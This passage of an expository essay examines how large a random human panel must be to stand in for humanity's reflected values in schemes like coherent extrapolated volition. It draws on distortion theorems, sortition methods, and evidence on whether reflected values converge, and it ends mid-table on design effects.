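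If everyone is equally likely to be selected, the members' mean distance to O, averaged over all draws, equals the population's. Each of the *N* − *n* people outside the panel is therefore, on average, farther from the panel's choice than from O by at most twice the population's mean distance to O. The members' total distance to the panel's choice is no greater than their total distance to O, so the average social cost is at most 1 + 2(*N* − *n*)/*N* = 3 − 2*n*/*N* times the best social cost. This bound is just under 3 for a panel of one and exactly 1 when everyone takes part.

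No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a compromise option lies just over 3 units from everyone, and for each possible panel there is also an option 3 units from its members and 9 from everyone else. Every panel chooses the option closest to its members. Unless the panel contains much of the population, that option's average distance from everyone is nearly three times that of the compromise, so a panel of a million does almost as badly as a panel of one. The example requires as many options as there are possible panels, a number with thousands of digits for panels of 1,000 people drawn from humanity.

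Random selection reduces the worst-case distortion. A single randomly drawn person achieves a worst case of 3. If a fixed rule picked the panel without randomness, a small panel's worst case would be at least about 5, and the panel would need at least a quarter of the population, or two billion people for humanity, before it could match 3.

However, giving everyone an equal chance of a place on the panel is not enough to bring the distortion close to 1. Suppose half the population is at point 0 on a line and half is at point 1, with one option at 1 and another just to the right of −1. If a coin toss decides which half becomes the panel, everyone has an equal chance of a place. But the people at 0 would choose the option near −1, which is slightly closer to them, although its average distance from the whole population is almost three times that of the other option. The expected distortion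 is therefore close to 2, even though the panel contains half the population. A simple random sample avoids this because it draws from both halves.

### Getting close to the best of a fixed list

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when a simple random sample chooses among *m* options, a panel with size proportional to ln(*m*/ε)/ε² has an expected distortion of at most 1 + ε, whatever the size of the population. The constant of proportionality is not specified here.

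The proof compares the population's best option with each worse option. The panel can choose the worse one only if its total distance from the members is no greater than the best option's. If the two options are a distance D apart, the triangle inequality implies that the difference between a person's distances to them lies between −D and D. If the population's average distance to the worse option is at least 1 + ε/2 times its average distance to the best, the average difference is at least εD/5 in favour of the best. By Serfling's inequality for draws without replacement, the chance that the panel's total distances reverse this order falls exponentially with *n*ε². Adding up the chances for all *m* options produces the logarithm in the bound.

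Terrible options need a separate argument, since even a tiny chance of choosing one a billion times as bad as the best would greatly raise the average loss. If an option is more than 73 times as bad as the best one, the panel chooses it only if at least a third of its members are far from the best option, and at most about one person in 18 in the population is that far away. The worse the option, the fewer such people there are, so the chance of choosing it falls quickly enough to offset how bad it is. Because of this, the bound doesn't depend on the population size.

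The published proof sets the panel size at 12.5 × ln(144*m*/ε)/ε². It applies Serfling's inequality with a range of D, although the differences range over 2D, and correcting this raises the multiplier from 12.5 to 50. The corrected formula gives these sizes:

| Number of options | Expected cost within 10% of the best | Expected cost within 1% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 5.1 million |
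| 10 | 48,000 | 5.9 million |
| 1 million | 105,000 | 11.7 million |

These panels are large enough, but much smaller ones may also be enough. In a two-option vote with equal stakes, a panel of 100 keeps the expected cost within 4% of the minimum.

A matching lower bound shows that the growth rate cannot be improved much. In the hard case, a compromise lies slightly less than 2 units from everyone, while each other option lies 1 unit from a random half of the population and 3 from the other half, which makes it slightly worse than the compromise. With a large number of these options, a small panel will probably contain unusually many supporters of at least one and choose it. Avoiding this takes a panel of order ln(*m*)/ε², whatever the selection method.

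With about ten million options and a permitted loss of one-thirtieth, the lower bound rules out panels of 50 people or fewer, while the corrected upper bound shows that about 1.1 million people are enough. The theorems establish how panel size must grow, but they leave the required size uncertain by a factor of more than 20,000.

The distortion can also be near 1 when a small minority strongly objects to the winning option. The triangle inequality means that each person's distances to two options add up to at least the distance between the options. If 0.1% of people are 700 units closer to the status quo than to a proposal, the two options are at least 700 units apart, so a supporter who prefers the proposal by 1 unit must be at least 349.5 units from it. The population's average cost is then about 350 whichever option wins, and wrongly approving the proposal adds only 0.1, so the distortion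 is 1.0003. A theorem that guarantees a distortion of at most 1.01 therefore doesn't protect these opponents.

### Very bad panels and how to exclude them

An expected value also allows for an occasional disaster. Suppose exactly 1,000 people in the world prefer option A to option B. Option A gives them a loss of 0 and everyone else a loss of 1, and option B does the reverse. If those 1,000 people happen to form the panel, they choose A, and the distortion is about eight million. The chance of drawing this panel is less than one in 10^7,000. Anyone who accepts even a tiny probability of error can ignore this case, but a guarantee for every possible panel must include it.

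Ebadian and Micha's selection method, Fair Greedy Capture, limits the loss. It requires at least approximate knowledge of where people are in the space. The method grows a circle around every person at the same speed until one circle contains *N*/*n* people, which is eight million for a panel of 1,000 drawn from humanity. It picks one of those people at random for the panel, sets the others aside, and continues with everyone who remains. Random draws fill any places left at the end in a way that gives everyone the same overall chance of selection.

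A tight cluster containing a third of the population receives roughly a third of the places, so a thousand people with unusual views can't fill the panel. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with at least three members, every panel this method can produce has a distortion of at most 127. With one or two members, the distortion can still grow with the population. The expected distortion is at most 1 + ε once the panel has on the order of ln(*m*/ε)/ε³ members, a weaker guarantee than simple random selection has.

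In experiments, Fair Greedy Capture nevertheless did better than simple random selection, both on average and in the worst draws. The experiments used 32,561 records from a 1994 American survey and 2,498 from Austria in 2018, and treated people as closer the more characteristics they shared, such as sex, education and marital status. The options were the people themselves, so a panel in effect chose the person most typical of its members. With panels of up to about 40, both methods approached a distortion of 1, but simple random selection still produced occasional bad panels. In the American data, about 8% of people had identical characteristics, and random panels sometimes included too few of them.

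These distances measure demographic similarity, however. For a panel on reflected values, they should measure how similar people's views would be after reflection. Nobody knows those views until the reflection has run, so the method would have to use present characteristics. The limit of 127 would then hold only if people who are alike now would also end up with similar views.

### Representative panels, budgets and outliers

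Brustle and colleagues begin by measuring how closely the panel resembles the population, using Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance. The population's values on some feature can be pictured as a heap of earth spread along a scale, and the panel's values as another heap of the same total size. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. A panel is ε-representative of a feature if this distance is at most ε.

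For example, suppose half the population is at 0 and half is at 1. If 52% of the panel is at 1, matching the population means moving 2% of the panel a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.02. If everyone on the panel is at 0.5, the panel has the right average, but every member must move by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. Comparing averages is enough when the panel decides between two fixed options. The Wasserstein distance matters when the panel chooses several things that serve different people, such as hospital sites, because a site halfway between two towns may serve neither.

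The first application is dividing a budget among *m* projects. Each person has a cost between 0 and 1 for every possible budget, and small changes to the budget change the cost only slightly. If the panel chooses the budget that is best for its members, a panel of order *m* ln(1/ε)/ε² keeps the population's expected average cost within ε of the minimum. The proof replaces the infinitely many budgets with a grid fine enough that every budget is close to some point on it. The grid has about (1/ε)^*m* points, and the required panel size grows with the logarithm of that number, so it grows in proportion to *m*.

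A panel of order *m*/ε² is also necessary. In the hard case, projects come in pairs and one project in each pair has slightly more supporters than the other, so the panel has to identify the more popular project in many near-ties at once. With 100 projects and a permitted loss of 0.01, *m*/ε² is a million, but the unstated multiplier could make the required panel much smaller or larger.

If the panel chooses a budget that is worse for its members than their best option by up to τ, the guarantee still limits the population's expected loss to at most τ + ε. A related theorem concerns fairness. A budget is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that makes every member better off. If a panel's budget is in the core for its own members, it is very probably close to the core for the population, and the panel size this requires is of nearly the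 same order as for the loss bound.

Brustle and colleagues also bound the chance of an outlier, a panel whose choice lies far from the population's best option. Let C be the average distance from people to that best option. For any *T* greater than 2, the panel's choice lies within *T* × C of it with probability at least 1 − δ if the panel has at least

2 ln(1/δ)/ln(*T*²/(4(*T* − 1)))

members, where δ is now the permitted risk. This formula has no hidden constant. For a risk of 1%, it gives 79 people at *T* = 3 and 33 at *T* = 4. At *T* = 3, reducing the risk to one in a million takes only 235 people. The number of options can be infinite.

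The guarantee is loose, since an option 3C away from the best one can be up to four times as far from the population on average. As *T* approaches 2, the required panel size grows without limit, and at *T* = 2 no size is enough. To see why, suppose half of humanity stands at each of two options. The average distance to either option is half the distance between them, so the options are exactly 2C apart, and about half of all panels choose the other option. A panel can therefore pick a completely different future from the one humanity would have picked without any loss by this measure, because both options are equally good on average.

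When options are unlimited, the panel size needed to get close to the minimum cost depends on how many independent ways the options can differ. If they vary along *t* dimensions, a panel of order *t* ln(1/ε)/ε² keeps the expected cost within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and order *t*/ε² is necessary in the worst case.

### Choosing several options for different groups

Some verdicts might consist of several choices, such as ten projects to support with humanity's resources, picked so that every sizeable group gets something it values. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) asks how many people must be consulted to pick *k* winners from *m* candidates in this way. Each person approves of some candidates. The basic standard, justified representation, requires that if at least a 1/*k* share of the population approves of the same candidate, at least one person in that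 group approves of a winner.

For *k* winners, a sample of order *k*⁴ ln(*m*) is enough, and some populations require at least order *k*³, ignoring factors logarithmic in *k*. A straightforward adaptation of the standard rules to samples takes order *k*⁵. The improved method uses one sample to find a roughly good set of winners, then uses fresh samples to test exchanges that replace large parts of the set at first and smaller parts later. For ten winners, *k*³ is 1,000 and *k*⁴ is 10,000, but the required sample size also depends on unknown multipliers and the logarithmic factors.

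A slightly stricter standard protects every group larger than 1/(*k* + 1) of the population, and no sample size guarantees it for every population. Suppose 122 people are choosing ten winners, and eleven blocs each approve of a different candidate. Ten of the blocs have 11 members and one has 12. Only the bloc of 12 exceeds one-eleventh of the population, so its candidate must win. If a sample of 121 people leaves out a member of that bloc, all eleven blocs look the same size, and the sample doesn't show which candidate must win.

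For a similar reason, sampling cannot certify that a given set of winners meets even the basic standard unless we know how far the set is from failing. An unrepresented group's share of the population could be just above or just below 1/*k*, and sampling cannot reliably distinguish the two, as with a vote whose margin is unknown.

Kehne shows that order *k*³ sampled ballots are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, unless the population has an unusual structure in which some set of *k* candidates divides almost everyone into nearly equal groups with little overlap. If one candidate has broad support, order *k*² ballots are enough. In tests on local budget votes in Warsaw and Amsterdam, with samples of 10 to 250 ballots, rules designed for proportionality succeeded with far fewer ballots than the theorems require.

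### Applying the theorems to reflection

All these results assume that each person's preferences are fixed before the panel is drawn. If people reflect alone, each person's distance from an option can represent how bad the option would be for them by the values they would hold after reflection. Finding these distances requires running the simulation, but they do not depend on who else is on the panel, so every bound applies unchanged.

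If people reflect together, a panel member may end up with different values from those they would have reached in a discussion among all of humanity. The budget theorem still gives a bound if this difference is limited. Suppose that taking part in a panel instead of the full discussion changes each person's cost for any budget by at most 0.05. Judged by the values its members would have reached in the full discussion, the panel's chosen budget then costs them at most 0.10 more than their best one, because the panel may underrate the chosen budget's cost by 0.05 and overrate the best budget's cost by 0.05. Setting τ to 0.10 gives an expected loss of at most 0.10 + ε for the population. A larger sample reduces ε but leaves the 0.10 unchanged unless it also changes the discussion. If panel discussion can change people's values without limit, there is no bound on the loss.

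Reflection also produces new options, but the bound that depends on ln(*m*) holds only if the list of options is fixed before the panel is drawn. A panel that can write its own proposals may write one that suits only its members, as in the example where the distortion is close to 3. The general bound of 3 − 2*n*/*N* and the outlier bound still hold, because they apply to any number of options.

Even the proposals a panel invents come, in principle, from a fixed list. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, is one of 2^24,000 possible pages. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 16,600, so by the corrected formula a panel of about 83 million people, or 1% of humanity, would keep the expected loss within 10% of the best possible page. Qiu uses similar reasoning for language models trained on people's judgements. There, the options are all the ways the model could behave,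 and the sample consists of individual people's answers to individual questions. Having a second panel vote on the first panel's proposal takes far fewer people, but it only protects against a proposal that is worse than the alternative on the ballot.

Options the panel doesn't think of are a more serious problem. Each proof about the cost of the panel's choice assumes that the panel could have chosen the population's best option but preferred another. If humanity as a whole would invent an option with an average cost of 1, and the best option anyone on the panel thinks of has an average cost of 20, the distortion is 20 even if the panel mirrors humanity perfectly. The limits of 3 and 127 would apply only if the reflection procedure gave every panel the options that the full discussion would have found.

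The theorems about distortion also assume that the panel chooses whatever has the lowest total cost for its members. Brustle and colleagues doubt that real panels do this, because they run out of time, some members misstate their preferences to get their way, and the panel may reject the lowest-cost option as unfair to some members. A simulation could remove the time limit and read preferences directly. But it would still need a common scale for comparing different people's costs, and it would have to add those costs up instead of, say, protecting whoever is worst off.

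If members only rank the options, their votes don't record how strongly they feel. A voting rule that uses only rankings can't guarantee a distortion below 3, or below 2.11 if it includes an element of chance, even when the whole population votes. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, show that conversation in very small groups can bring distortion below these limits. They doubt that hundreds of people in one discussion would find the best option for the group, since psychological experiments have found pressure to conform in groups of about five.

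In this scheme, many random groups each compare two options. An option scores a point for every other option it beats in most groups, and the highest score wins. If each group has three people and picks the option with the smaller total distance from its members, the distortion is at most 2.78. Groups with on the order of 1/ε people reduce it to at most 1 + ε, however many options there are, although the total number of people still grows with ln(*m*)/ε², where *m* is the number of options. The groups could instead discuss the whole list with the same result, as long as each ranks all the options by total distance from its members. If each group names only its favourite, it may pick an option tailored to its own members, and the distortion cannot fall below 3 for groups of any fixed size.

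In the second model, the outcome of a conversation depends partly on chance. Each option wins with a probability equal to its supporters' share of the total strength of feeling in the group, as if members changed their minds in those proportions and one of them then decided. With groups of four, the distortion is at most 1.91. This bound requires that people with strong preferences have more influence than people who hardly care. The bound weakens as the outcome depends less on strength of feeling, and it then no longer approaches 1 as the groups grow.

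## How the required size depends on whether reflected values converge

If reflection brought everyone to the same values, a panel of one would be enough to represent humanity. If it left people as divided as they are now, or more divided, the panel would have to be large enough to measure the division. The required size therefore depends partly on the philosophical question of whether people who know more and think for longer come to want the same things.

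### Slow learning and small panels

In online discussions of CEV, supporters of sampling have argued that a few people are enough because the AI uses each person as evidence for a general description of what humans value on reflection, not as a vote. They expect the error to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in an ordinary poll. In their view, the AI would almost at once find the values that all humans share, and it could treat the remaining differences as small adjustments to a common pattern.

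The 1/√*n* rule applies when what is being learned has a fixed number of unknowns, as an average does. Nobody has set a limit on how complicated a description of human values might have to be, since another special case could always matter to somebody. Without such a limit, errors often fall more slowly than 1/√*n*, and some standard methods never reach the right answer. Critics who raise this objection conclude, surprisingly, that slow learning favours a small panel, because if each extra person teaches the AI so little, it loses little by stopping early.

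That conclusion does not follow, because the gain from adding a person is different from the error that remains. Suppose a panel of one has an error of 1, and compare a fast rate of 1/√*n* with a slow rate of 1/*n*^0.1. At 1,000 people, the error is 0.03 at the fast rate and 0.50 at the slow one. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 people at the fast rate and ten billion at the slow rate, which is more people than there are. Adding people may even reduce error more when learning is slow. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 people removes 0.02 of error at the fast rate and 0.10 at the slow rate, because much more error remains at the slow rate.

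The critics are right if people are expensive to consult. When each person costs more than about 1/800 of the starting error, the panel that minimizes error plus cost is smaller at the slow rate than at the fast rate. But when each person costs a millionth of the starting error, the best panel has about 6,300 people at the fast rate and 35,000 at the slow rate. If extra people taught the AI nothing, one person would be the cheapest choice, but the low cost would not make the verdict more accurate.

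Supporters of sampling have the better reply that single features of the result can converge as the sample grows, even if the full description never does. The share of people who would say yes to a fixed question is one number, and a random sample of *n* people estimates it with a standard error of at most 1/(2√*n*), however complicated the values behind the answers are. Slow learning is therefore a much smaller problem for an AI answering a particular question than for one building a complete account of human values.

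### Four patterns of reflected views

If reflected values fully converge, so that everyone would reach the same verdict, a panel of any size has no sampling error. The post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* defends a similar but weaker claim. It disputes the common view that Putin would still do terrible things with the world if he had everything he wanted, no need to hold on to power, and the chance to become wiser and learn any fact. This claim is weaker because one person's reflected values can be acceptable to others without being the same as theirs. As its title indicates, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* takes the opposite view.

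Reflection may lead people towards a single shared answer, with each person missing it by a different amount. If these errors are independent, centred on the shared answer, and have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the average of 100 people has a standard error of 2 points, and the average of 1,600 people has a standard error of 0.5 points. The average of all humanity would miss the shared answer by about 0.0002 points, so it makes no practical difference whether the sample is used to estimate the shared answer or humanity's average.

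**Stable camps.** Reflection may instead leave people in a few camps that further thought does not merge. If 90% of humanity is in one camp and 10% in the other, the majority in a random panel of five matches humanity's 99% of the time. If the camps are 52% and 48%, the panel needs about 3,400 people to be as reliable.

A small panel can identify the majority view but may still reveal little about minority views. A random panel of five has a 59% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population, and it takes 44 people to have a 99% chance of including at least one member. This matters for CEV, in which strong opposition from a minority can block an action. It also matters for the argument about Putin. If one person in ten would reach terrible values on reflection, a panel of one would have a 10% chance of choosing them, and a majority vote among five would reduce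 that chance to just under 1%.

If people's reflected views are nearly all different, a panel cannot contain most of them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample misses. Here, the estimate is the fraction of panel members whose view nobody else on the panel shares. If 400 members of a panel of 1,000 hold such views, then about 40% of humanity holds views that are missing from the panel.

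This works because a member picked at random has a 400 in 1,000 chance of holding a view that none of the other 999 shares. Every member is an equally random draw from humanity, so this is also an estimate of the chance that a newly drawn person would bring a view that 999 others had not. The estimate doesn't identify the missing views, but it limits how common any of them can be. A view held by 0.5% of humanity has less than a 1% chance of being absent from a panel of 1,000, so nearly all of the missing 40% must consist of rarer views, and there must be roughly 80 or more of them.

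Enlarging the panel may reduce the missing share only slowly. If the share fell in proportion to 1/*n*^0.2, where *n* is the panel size, reducing it from 40% with 1,000 people to 4% would take a panel of 100 million.

The result also depends on how finely one sorts the views. Twenty yes-or-no questions about value have about a million possible combinations of answers, and 33 have more combinations than there are people alive. If people divide evenly and independently on 20 such questions, almost every member of a panel of 1,000 has a combination that no other member shares, so the estimated share of people whose combination is missing from the panel is close to 100%. But about 4,600 people are enough to measure support on each of the 20 questions to within 3 percentage points.

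| Reflected views | Task | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | Find the shared verdict | 1 |
| One answer, errors of 20 points | Estimate it to within 1 point (95%) | 1,537 |
| Camps of 90% and 10% | Find the majority (99%) | 5 |
| Camps of 90% and 10% | Include someone from the minority (99%) | 44 |
| Camps of 52% and 48% | Find the majority (99%) | 3,400 |
| 20 independent, evenly split questions | Measure support on each to within 3 points (99%) | 4,600 |
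| 20 independent, evenly split questions | Meet half of all combinations of answers | 727,000 |

### What a panel's agreement shows

A designer does not know in advance which of these patterns holds, but a panel gives some evidence. If 300 randomly chosen people reflect separately and all reach the same verdict, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of humanity would dissent. This is because, if 1% would dissent, the chance of drawing no dissenter would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%. For a unanimous panel of *n* people, the upper limit on dissent at the same confidence level is about 3/*n*.

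If a random panel of 300 people agrees unanimously after reflection, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of humanity would disagree, but that could still be 80 million people. Lowering the limit to one in a million, or 8,000 people, requires a unanimous panel of three million. A unanimous panel of five rules out only dissent above 45%. These limits hold only if the panel members reflected separately.

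How much a unanimous sample should raise someone's confidence in full convergence depends on the alternative they are considering. Someone who thinks it equally likely that everyone agrees or that 10% dissent can be practically certain that everyone agrees after 300 unanimous verdicts. If the alternative is that one person in a thousand dissents, the same evidence raises the probability of full convergence only from 50% to 57%, because a sample of 300 would probably contain no dissenters anyway.

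A divided panel is harder to interpret, because a split of 60 to 40 could mean either that there is one shared answer and 40% of people missed it, or that there are two camps. The panel size needed to find the majority is the same in both cases, but people who made a mistake would be glad to have the majority correct them, whereas members of a camp would lose. Having the same people reflect again with different chance details would help distinguish these cases, since someone who missed the answer by accident would sometimes change sides. However, an error rooted in upbringing might return every time and look like membership of a camp.

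### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky imagines people who know more, think faster and have the characters they wish they had, and who also "had grown up farther together". Each of these changes could remove a source of disagreement. Knowledge settles disputes about facts, better thinking exposes mistakes that people would admit if shown them, and growing up together replaces separate upbringings with a shared one. People are also very similar to one another compared with all the minds that could exist. If most present disagreement comes from ignorance, error and separation, little of it should remain after reflection.

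Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is sceptical that reflected values will converge but gives several reasons to think they might. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Over the last few centuries, prevailing values have moved so far towards liberal democracy that most non-democracies pretend to be democratic. Future AI advisers could also be less biased and more open-minded than the wisest moral thinkers alive today.

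Some apparent conflicts may arise because people only roughly understand their own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) treats stated preferences as provisional and argues that reflecting on them can avert or soften such conflicts. For example, two heirs who want the same house may discover that one cares about the garden and the other about the money. They no longer want incompatible things, but their values still differ, so a panel would need to include both kinds of person to find the solution.

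Agreement is most plausible on things that nearly every goal requires. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) names accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as conditions for almost any set of goals to succeed. It claims objectivity only for these means and leaves ultimate ends to a plurality of views. If the paper is right, a handful of people could establish that an AI should give accurate information, but not what ends that information should ultimately serve.

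CEV needs only partial convergence, because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. This makes the proposal safer if people stay divided, but the AI still needs a large panel to find out whether a strongly opposed minority exists.

### The case for lasting or growing divergence

The post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the further people's values are extrapolated, the harder it becomes to make them coherent. A fundamentalist Christian, a total utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat the people around them in much the same way. Their ideologies matter more to how they vote or give to charity, and most to how they would redesign the universe, where one person's paradise may be hell for the others. CEV concerns ideals of this last sort, so the post suggests making humanity's present wishes coherent first and extrapolating afterwards.

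A commenter who writes as one of CEV's designers replies that extrapolation would mostly remove this abstract thinking. The AI would tell people what it expects each plan to lead to, so that they would judge concrete lives instead of slogans. The reply is persuasive about people whose ideal rests on a false picture of the result, but less so about people who see exactly what life in the rival utopia would be like and still don't want it. Another commenter points out that the agreement in daily life may also be shallow, since social pressure makes people behave alike without making them value the same things.

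Forethought adds that people agree about health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfying preferences would both cure diseases today. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, and the second would see little value in that.

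The essay also gives reasons to doubt that past agreement came from reflection. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move much further apart as they reflect more, just as walkers who start from the same spot are close together after 10 metres whatever directions they chose, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

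People who converge on a whole moral theory may still disagree about what it requires. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, may disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such open choices free parameters. If there were 33 independent free parameters and 90% of people gave the same answer on each, only about 3% would share the majority's answer on all of them.

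Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes how reflection might fail to converge even for one person. The order in which someone reads novels or has experiences may change their final values, even if they eventually read and experience everything. They must also decide how much weight to give simple principles that conflict with their intuitions, and if values have no truth independent of people's attitudes, no fact settles the right weight. One person could then have many reflected selves who disagree, and even a census of humanity could give different results depending on the order in which people read and experienced things.

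Carlsmith nevertheless expects limited agreement among these selves. Few of them seem likely to try to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. A panel could therefore be good at ruling things out but remain divided about what to do instead. He also worries that views might converge because some idea captures every mind that considers it, including minds that tried to avoid it. All panels would then agree and the sampling error would be zero, but people today might regard the verdict as a disaster.

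Whether reflected values converge depends partly on whether there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants. If there are, and reflection tends to find them, people's moral beliefs should consist of a shared answer plus individual errors. But Forethought points out that the truth might strike most people as alien, and that people might learn it without wanting to act on it, or prefer not to learn it. Panel members could then agree about what is right but disagree about what they want an AI to do. If there are no such truths, convergence would require people to reach the same values from different starting points by different methods of reflection, which Forethought considers unlikely.

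Experts in ethics are the closest available example of people who have reflected for a long time. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), there is currently no list of values on which all moral philosophers, moral psychologists, legal scholars and medical ethicists would agree. It describes their disagreements as centring on particular principles, each of which could form the basis of a coherent list. This pattern looks more like stable camps than like random errors around a single answer. But a human career is very short compared with idealized reflection, so experts' disagreement is only weak evidence about where much longer thought would lead. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which sets out a programme for AI that helps people flourish, does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint, so it does not depend on whether reflected values converge.

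### Experiments on reflection and discussion

Short experiments have found movement in both directions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Participants read a neutral introduction and rated their position on a seven-point scale. They spent the next seven minutes watching an unrelated video, reflecting in writing, or answering questions from a chatbot built to prompt reflection without steering it. Each group then discussed its policy by text.

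Written reflection left people with more extreme positions than the video did. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.041), but it was one of many exploratory comparisons made without correcting for multiple testing, so it could easily be a chance result. Discussion, by contrast, narrowed the gap between the two most distant members of a group by 0.37 points after the video, 0.45 after written reflection and 0.56 after the chatbot.

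This narrowing took place within groups of three, but sampling error depends on whether different panels end up in the same place, and groups can each reach agreement at different points on the scale. The average position did move in the same direction under all three conditions, by about a third of a point against facial recognition and against work requirements. It hardly changed on broadcasting.

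How people reflect may matter as much as how long they reflect. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Fernbach and others in which people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less extreme, unlike people who listed reasons for their position. An AI that simulated reflection would have to choose between such methods, and its choice could affect how large a panel it needed.

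*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) comes closer to moral values. Its experiment used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Some participants saw how divided other people were, some saw how certain others were, and some saw both, but none saw any arguments. All three kinds of information made participants more likely to weaken their judgments and more likely to strengthen them, so learning what others thought did not move everyone towards the middle.

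None of these participants reflected for more than a few minutes, and most of the questions were about policies or everyday quarrels. The experiments show that neither reflection nor information about others automatically narrows disagreement, but they provide very little evidence about what a thousand years of thought would do.

### Why longer reflection can raise or lower the required size

Suppose people's views on a numerical scale start with a standard deviation of 10 points, a variance of 100. Estimating the average to within 1 point at 95% confidence then takes 384 people. If each stage of reflection shifts each person's view by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, it adds 25 to the variance. After 12 stages the variance is 400, and the same precision takes 1,537 people.

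If each stage also removes 20% of everyone's distance from a shared answer, this pull multiplies the old variance by 0.8², or 0.64, before the random movement adds 25. The variance settles at 25/(1 − 0.64), or about 69, and the required panel falls to 267. With the same amount of random movement, this modest pull makes longer reflection reduce the required size by nearly a third instead of quadrupling it.

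The panel size required for a vote depends more on the margin than on the spread of opinion. Reflection that turns a 52–48 split into a 60–40 split reduces the required panel from 3,400 to about 130. Going from 60–40 to 50.5–49.5 raises it to about 54,000. People's values can become more alike while the vote becomes harder to call. This happens if everyone moves close to indifference and about half remain on each side, in which case a wrong verdict would matter little to anyone.

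The length of reflection therefore helps define the target, as well as affecting the resources required. Stopping early to keep views close together would make a small panel more accurate, but only about what people would conclude after a short time. If the target is what they would conclude after a long time, stopping early reduces sampling error but adds error from any difference between the early and later conclusions.

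### When disagreement lasts, the combining rule matters more

If reflected values converge fully, every sensible way of combining views, including a vote, an average and a randomly chosen dictator, gives the verdict that everyone shares. When people remain divided into camps, these methods can give different results even if the panel reproduces humanity perfectly.

For example, 40% of people might prefer future A, then C, then B. Another 35% prefer B, then C, then A, and the remaining 25% prefer C, then B, then A. If the most popular first choice wins, the verdict is A. If the least popular first choice drops out and the other two face a runoff, C is eliminated and B beats A by 60 to 40. If the winner is the future that beats each of the others in a direct vote, the verdict is C, which beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35.

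Under each of these three rules, a panel of 2,000 people gives the same verdict as all of humanity at least 99% of the time. A larger panel would make each verdict more certain but would not bring the three verdicts closer together. The choice of rule therefore determines which of three futures results, and beyond this panel size, further work on the rule is worth more than adding people.

If 52% of people want some quantity to be 0 and 48% want it to be 100, a panel of 10,000 can estimate the average of 48 to within about a point, although nobody wants 48. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) raises this problem for language models, whose single moderate answer can hide several groups of people with incompatible values.

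Some decision rules don't pick a single winner. Forethought imagines that most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. A majority vote could instead ban things that only the minority values. Trade works best when groups want different things, so people with similar values can be harder to satisfy together. Two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

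Rules that protect small groups bring back the need for a large panel. Forethought considers trade with groups as small as one person in a million, which is 8,000 people worldwide. A panel of 1,000 would leave such a group out 99.9% of the time. If the panel's members divided the future equally, the group would nearly always get nothing, but it would get a thousand times its share if one of its members was drawn. Its share would be fair on average, but a group that needed few resources would much prefer a small guaranteed share. A panel would need 4.6 million members to have a 99% chance of including at least one person from the group.

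## What happens when panel members influence one another

The panel sizes in the earlier sections mostly assume that each member reflects alone. Once members talk, they pick up one another's arguments, and people from the same discussion tend to end up more alike than people from different ones. Each extra person in a group then adds less new information, so the standard error no longer falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people. Discussion also adds randomness that a poll lacks, because the same people might have reached another conclusion if someone else had spoken first.

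### How many people a discussion group is worth

Suppose a panel splits at random into groups of *m* people, each group talks, and every member then gives a final view as a number. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the final views of two members of the same group. It is 0 if talking in groups has no effect on members' views, and 1 if everyone within a group agrees exactly but the groups differ from one another.

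Let σ² be the variance of the final views. The sum of the views in one group has a variance of *m*σ², plus ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of members. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the group's average:

σ²/*m* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If the *m* members of a group were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/*m*. A correlation of ρ between members multiplies that variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would provide the same precision. With groups of 12 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.1, so a panel of 1,008 people in 84 such groups has an effective sample size of 480.

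A group never counts for more than 1/ρ independent people, or ten when ρ is 0.1, however large it grows. The table shows roughly how many independent people 1,000 panel members count for when split into groups of different sizes.

| People per group | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 980 | 833 | 500 |
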